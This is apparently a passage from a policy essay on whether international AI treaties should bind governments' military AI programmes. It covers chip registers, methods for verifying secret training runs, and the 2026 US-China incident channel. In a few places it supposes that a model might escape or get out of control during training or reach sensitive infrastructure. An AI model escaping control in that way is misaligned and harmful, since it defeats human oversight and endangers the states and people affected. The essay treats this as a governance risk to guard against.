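At the chip speed in the licence example, 1,000 chips would need almost 32 years to perform 10^27 operations. If sites had to register at 1,000 chips, a ministry that wanted to finish within a year using unregistered sites would need at least 32 of them working together. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, four sites would be enough. The lower threshold would also cover some universities and ordinary cloud providers, so some people who pose little risk would have to do paperwork.

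Registration would show the other states how much computing power State A's government owned, which they need to know to judge how much risk the exemption leaves. It would not by itself limit what State A trained. A stricter version would require every registered facility to demonstrate that it was not carrying out a training run above the ceiling.

New START is a precedent for counting military assets. From 2011 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged the numbers and locations of their long-range nuclear weapons under the treaty, without having to reveal their war plans. A register of military data centres would similarly leave their workloads secret, but a rival could use it to choose which buildings to bomb or hack. Governments might accept a total for each country more readily than a list of addresses.

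### Finding a hidden state programme

Any of these clauses would be more useful if State B could detect a breach. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the hardest case, in which a well-resourced government tries to deceive the others. They recommend that states track chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders can monitor and covert sites may be difficult to find. Those sites may also be increasingly able to work together on one training run.

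Suppose State A splits a run of 10^27 operations among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. At the speed in the licence example, the run takes about 116 days, or somewhat longer because the sites must exchange data. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a single site with all 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts, and satellite images would probably reveal its construction. Each of the 20 smaller sites would draw 7.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. The largest future runs would be much harder to hide. Belfield estimates that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts, the output of one of the biggest nuclear power plants.

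Inspectors could start tracking chips immediately if states let them in. They would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none left. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's approximate location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This requires tamper-resistant chips, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

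Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to find out:

- A data centre could keep a record of its work, and a verifier could rerun samples of it in a facility that both sides trust.
- Engineers could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that the chips could still run a finished model but could not efficiently train a large one together.
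- A sealed processor beside each chip could check its memory against the declared work without revealing the contents.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of the sealed processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They still thought verification of many agreements was likely feasible, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored country. Intrusive access can often replace missing technology, but this duty is designed to avoid such access, so the version that intrudes least on the military also depends most on unfinished technology.

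The supply chain may also become harder to monitor. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that includes cooperation against AI technology smuggling, according to the US government's international broadcaster, VOA (2026). China did not sign, and it is building its own chip industry. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said Chinese companies order few of the American chips they may buy because they are trying to develop their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, a tracking system that covers only American designs would miss much of the hardware available to a Chinese state programme.

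Insiders might notice things that don't appear in chip records. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. But an engineer who spoke up at a secret military site would take a serious personal risk, and the site's own government would be the least likely to protect them.

### Warnings between governments

Governments have already agreed to warn each other about accidents in military programmes. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of one of their nuclear weapons, and neither had to open a base. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which Swedish monitors detected before the Soviet Union announced it, governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months. It covers all nuclear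 reactors, but notice of accidents with nuclear weapons remains voluntary.

Although an AI equivalent would not directly make state programmes safer, it would give other states time to disconnect their systems and might stop them from mistaking an escaped model for an attack. Such a mistake is plausible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

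The United States and China have begun to build such a channel. When they discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent described a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*), which was close to the approach of Resolution 1540. The scope had widened by September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first formal AI dialogue (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

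After the summit in Washington that month, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither limits the channel to incidents at private companies, so on its face it could cover a model built by a defence ministry. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which might be a more natural channel for reporting a military accident.

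Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the channel should not rest on a verbal promise. It calls for the two sides to agree on which events they must report, such as a model escaping or getting out of control, how quickly and with what information they must report them, and what happens if one side fails to do so. A text with those terms would be stronger than clause 12, which has no penalty.

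Progress was slow in November. Bessent said the channel would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Shortly before the leaders met in Shenzhen, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but again gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the round had taken place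 or that the channel was working.

By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but gives no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

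This understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, not how they develop it. State A could require an officer's approval for every missile and still let its defence ministry finish the suspended run. If a model escaped during training, it would do so before any officer's approval was required.

The understanding weakens the claim that governments will accept no limit on their own military AI. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent describes a broader commitment. But governments give up little by making either promise, because few generals want to hand command to a machine. According to TechRadar, Bessent also stressed that cooperation would not prevent either country from seeking a technological advantage. A limit on development would prevent them from doing so.

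### The clauses applied to State A's suspended run

The table assumes that State A's defence ministry takes over the suspended run, whose estimated risk is twice the common ceiling, and finishes it without adding safeguards.

| Clause | Is the ministry's run lawful? | Main cost to State A | How State B might detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due regard | Yes, if the ministry has rules that consider the risk | Writing the rules | Only if State A publishes them |
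| Practicable compliance | Only if better safeguards would be impracticable or impair operations | Safety staff and some delay | Hardly at all, unless a domestic inspectorate reports publicly |
| Single responsibility | No | The freedom to exceed the ceiling | Chip monitoring, intelligence or an accident |
| Declaration and transfer | Yes, but the company needs a licence to use the model afterwards | Little, because declaring is optional | The company's product does not match its licensed runs |
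| Facilities | Yes, if the site is on the register | Revealing the size and perhaps the location of its computing | Chip sales records, satellites or inspections |
| Warning | Yes, but State A must report an escape | Embarrassment and some military secrecy | The model turns up in foreign systems |

Only single responsibility would forbid the run outright, and compliance with it would be very hard to check without other measures. The most useful combination of the easier measures is probably the transfer rule, practicable compliance with a domestic inspectorate, and the facility register. Together they would not stop a government determined to take the risk, but they would stop companies from getting around a refusal by passing the model to a ministry, put someone other than the project's managers in charge of its safety, and give other states a rough idea of how large state programmes had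 become.

### Proposals that bind states outright

Some published proposals restrict governments from the start. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations by both governments and companies. That limit is a thousandth of the trigger in the model clauses. States would monitor even small clusters, starting at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The draft would also prohibit some AI research, because better methods could make a small run dangerous.

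The draft agreement would bring almost all state programmes under the rule if states complied. It would require an enormous sacrifice from the United States and China, which would have to give up all frontier training until experts knew how to do it safely. The draft's supporters would answer that a lighter agreement does not address a danger as large as extinction. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for their version does not yet exist.

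Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might later relax a similar cap. He assumes that NATO's members and China sign it, and that none of them can physically halt another's development. The main reason to comply would then be the damage to a violator's reputation. Under this assumption, a treaty that binds defence ministries differs less in practice from the single responsibility clause. Both make State A's secret run unlawful, but State B would have little chance of proving the violation under either without good verification. The extra burden of a full treaty is justified mainly by the access it gives to inspectors.

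Finke also recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. A ministry with 100,000 chips would also need about four months to finish State A's suspended run. The notice period would therefore delay the run by about as long as it would take to finish, and other governments would at least know that it was coming.

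The ban that Belfield proposes on chip imports by countries without certified regulation would also put pressure on state programmes. The regulation he describes is aimed at companies, but a defence ministry that relied on foreign chips would lose access to them if its government failed to regulate. The ban would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese chips improved.

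Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project. They would begin with a pilot, increase investment gradually, absorb the remaining projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. He expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than separate efforts by companies or single governments. But if the duty covered only private developers, absorbing those projects could exempt nearly all allied frontier training. The allies would need a rule for their own project from the start, because the agreements with adversaries would come last.

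### Extending the duty later

Negotiators could leave state programmes out at first and write their later inclusion into the text:

13. **Extension.** Clauses 1 to 4 shall apply to state programmes from 1 January 2032, or from an earlier date if a licensed model passes a listed capability test.

This would let states regulate companies now, while they still do nearly all frontier training, and develop verification in the intervening years. Finke judges conditions for relaxing a cap by how accurately they track the risk, how well they preserve sovereignty, how easily states can verify them and whether they have precedents. The same tests apply to a trigger that tightens a rule.

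A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on how dangerous the models have become, and it would encourage ministries to start their riskiest runs in 2031. A capability test would follow the danger more closely, but states would argue about the result. Finke discusses an expert council that could settle such arguments, but warns that governments may see it as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. The clause above uses tests of licensed private models because regulators would already have the results. This works only while private models are at least as capable as secret state ones.

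A trigger based on computing power would avoid some of this. The duty could extend to state programmes once governments owned or reserved more than, say, 10% of the chips on the facility register. States with small programmes would keep the exemption for as long as it did little harm. They would have a reason to hide chips or rent them through companies, so the trigger would depend on the register's accuracy.

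Promises to widen an agreement later have a mixed record. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, they promised to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which was not ready to sign until 1993. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its members to pursue disarmament talks since 1970. All five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons, though France and China did not join until 1992. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was more successful. It gave developing countries ten extra years before its controls applied to them, and the controls then took effect without a new negotiation. Richer members helped them pay to comply.

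The Montreal Protocol suggests that the extension to state programmes should be automatic, but the protocol delayed its rules for countries that lacked money and technology. An AI treaty would delay them for the armed forces of the strongest states, which could become more attached to their programmes during the delay and would be hard to win over with money. These states might refuse to sign a text with an automatic extension, or demand a vote before it took effect and then use the vote to block it. US senators would also be reluctant to approve a future limit on the military if its meaning depended on tests that nobody had designed yet.

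A state that signed could still give notice in August 2031 and leave the agreement before the extension began. Negotiators could require longer notice, but governments that feared being trapped might then refuse to join. Negotiators could also end a withdrawing state's access to other members' chips and markets, but that would deter chip-importing countries far more than chip-making ones.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, an automatic extension to state programmes is also unlikely, because it would amount to such a treaty taking effect later. The transfer rule and the domestic inspectorate are more likely, because a government could adopt both in its own law without waiting for a rival to agree.
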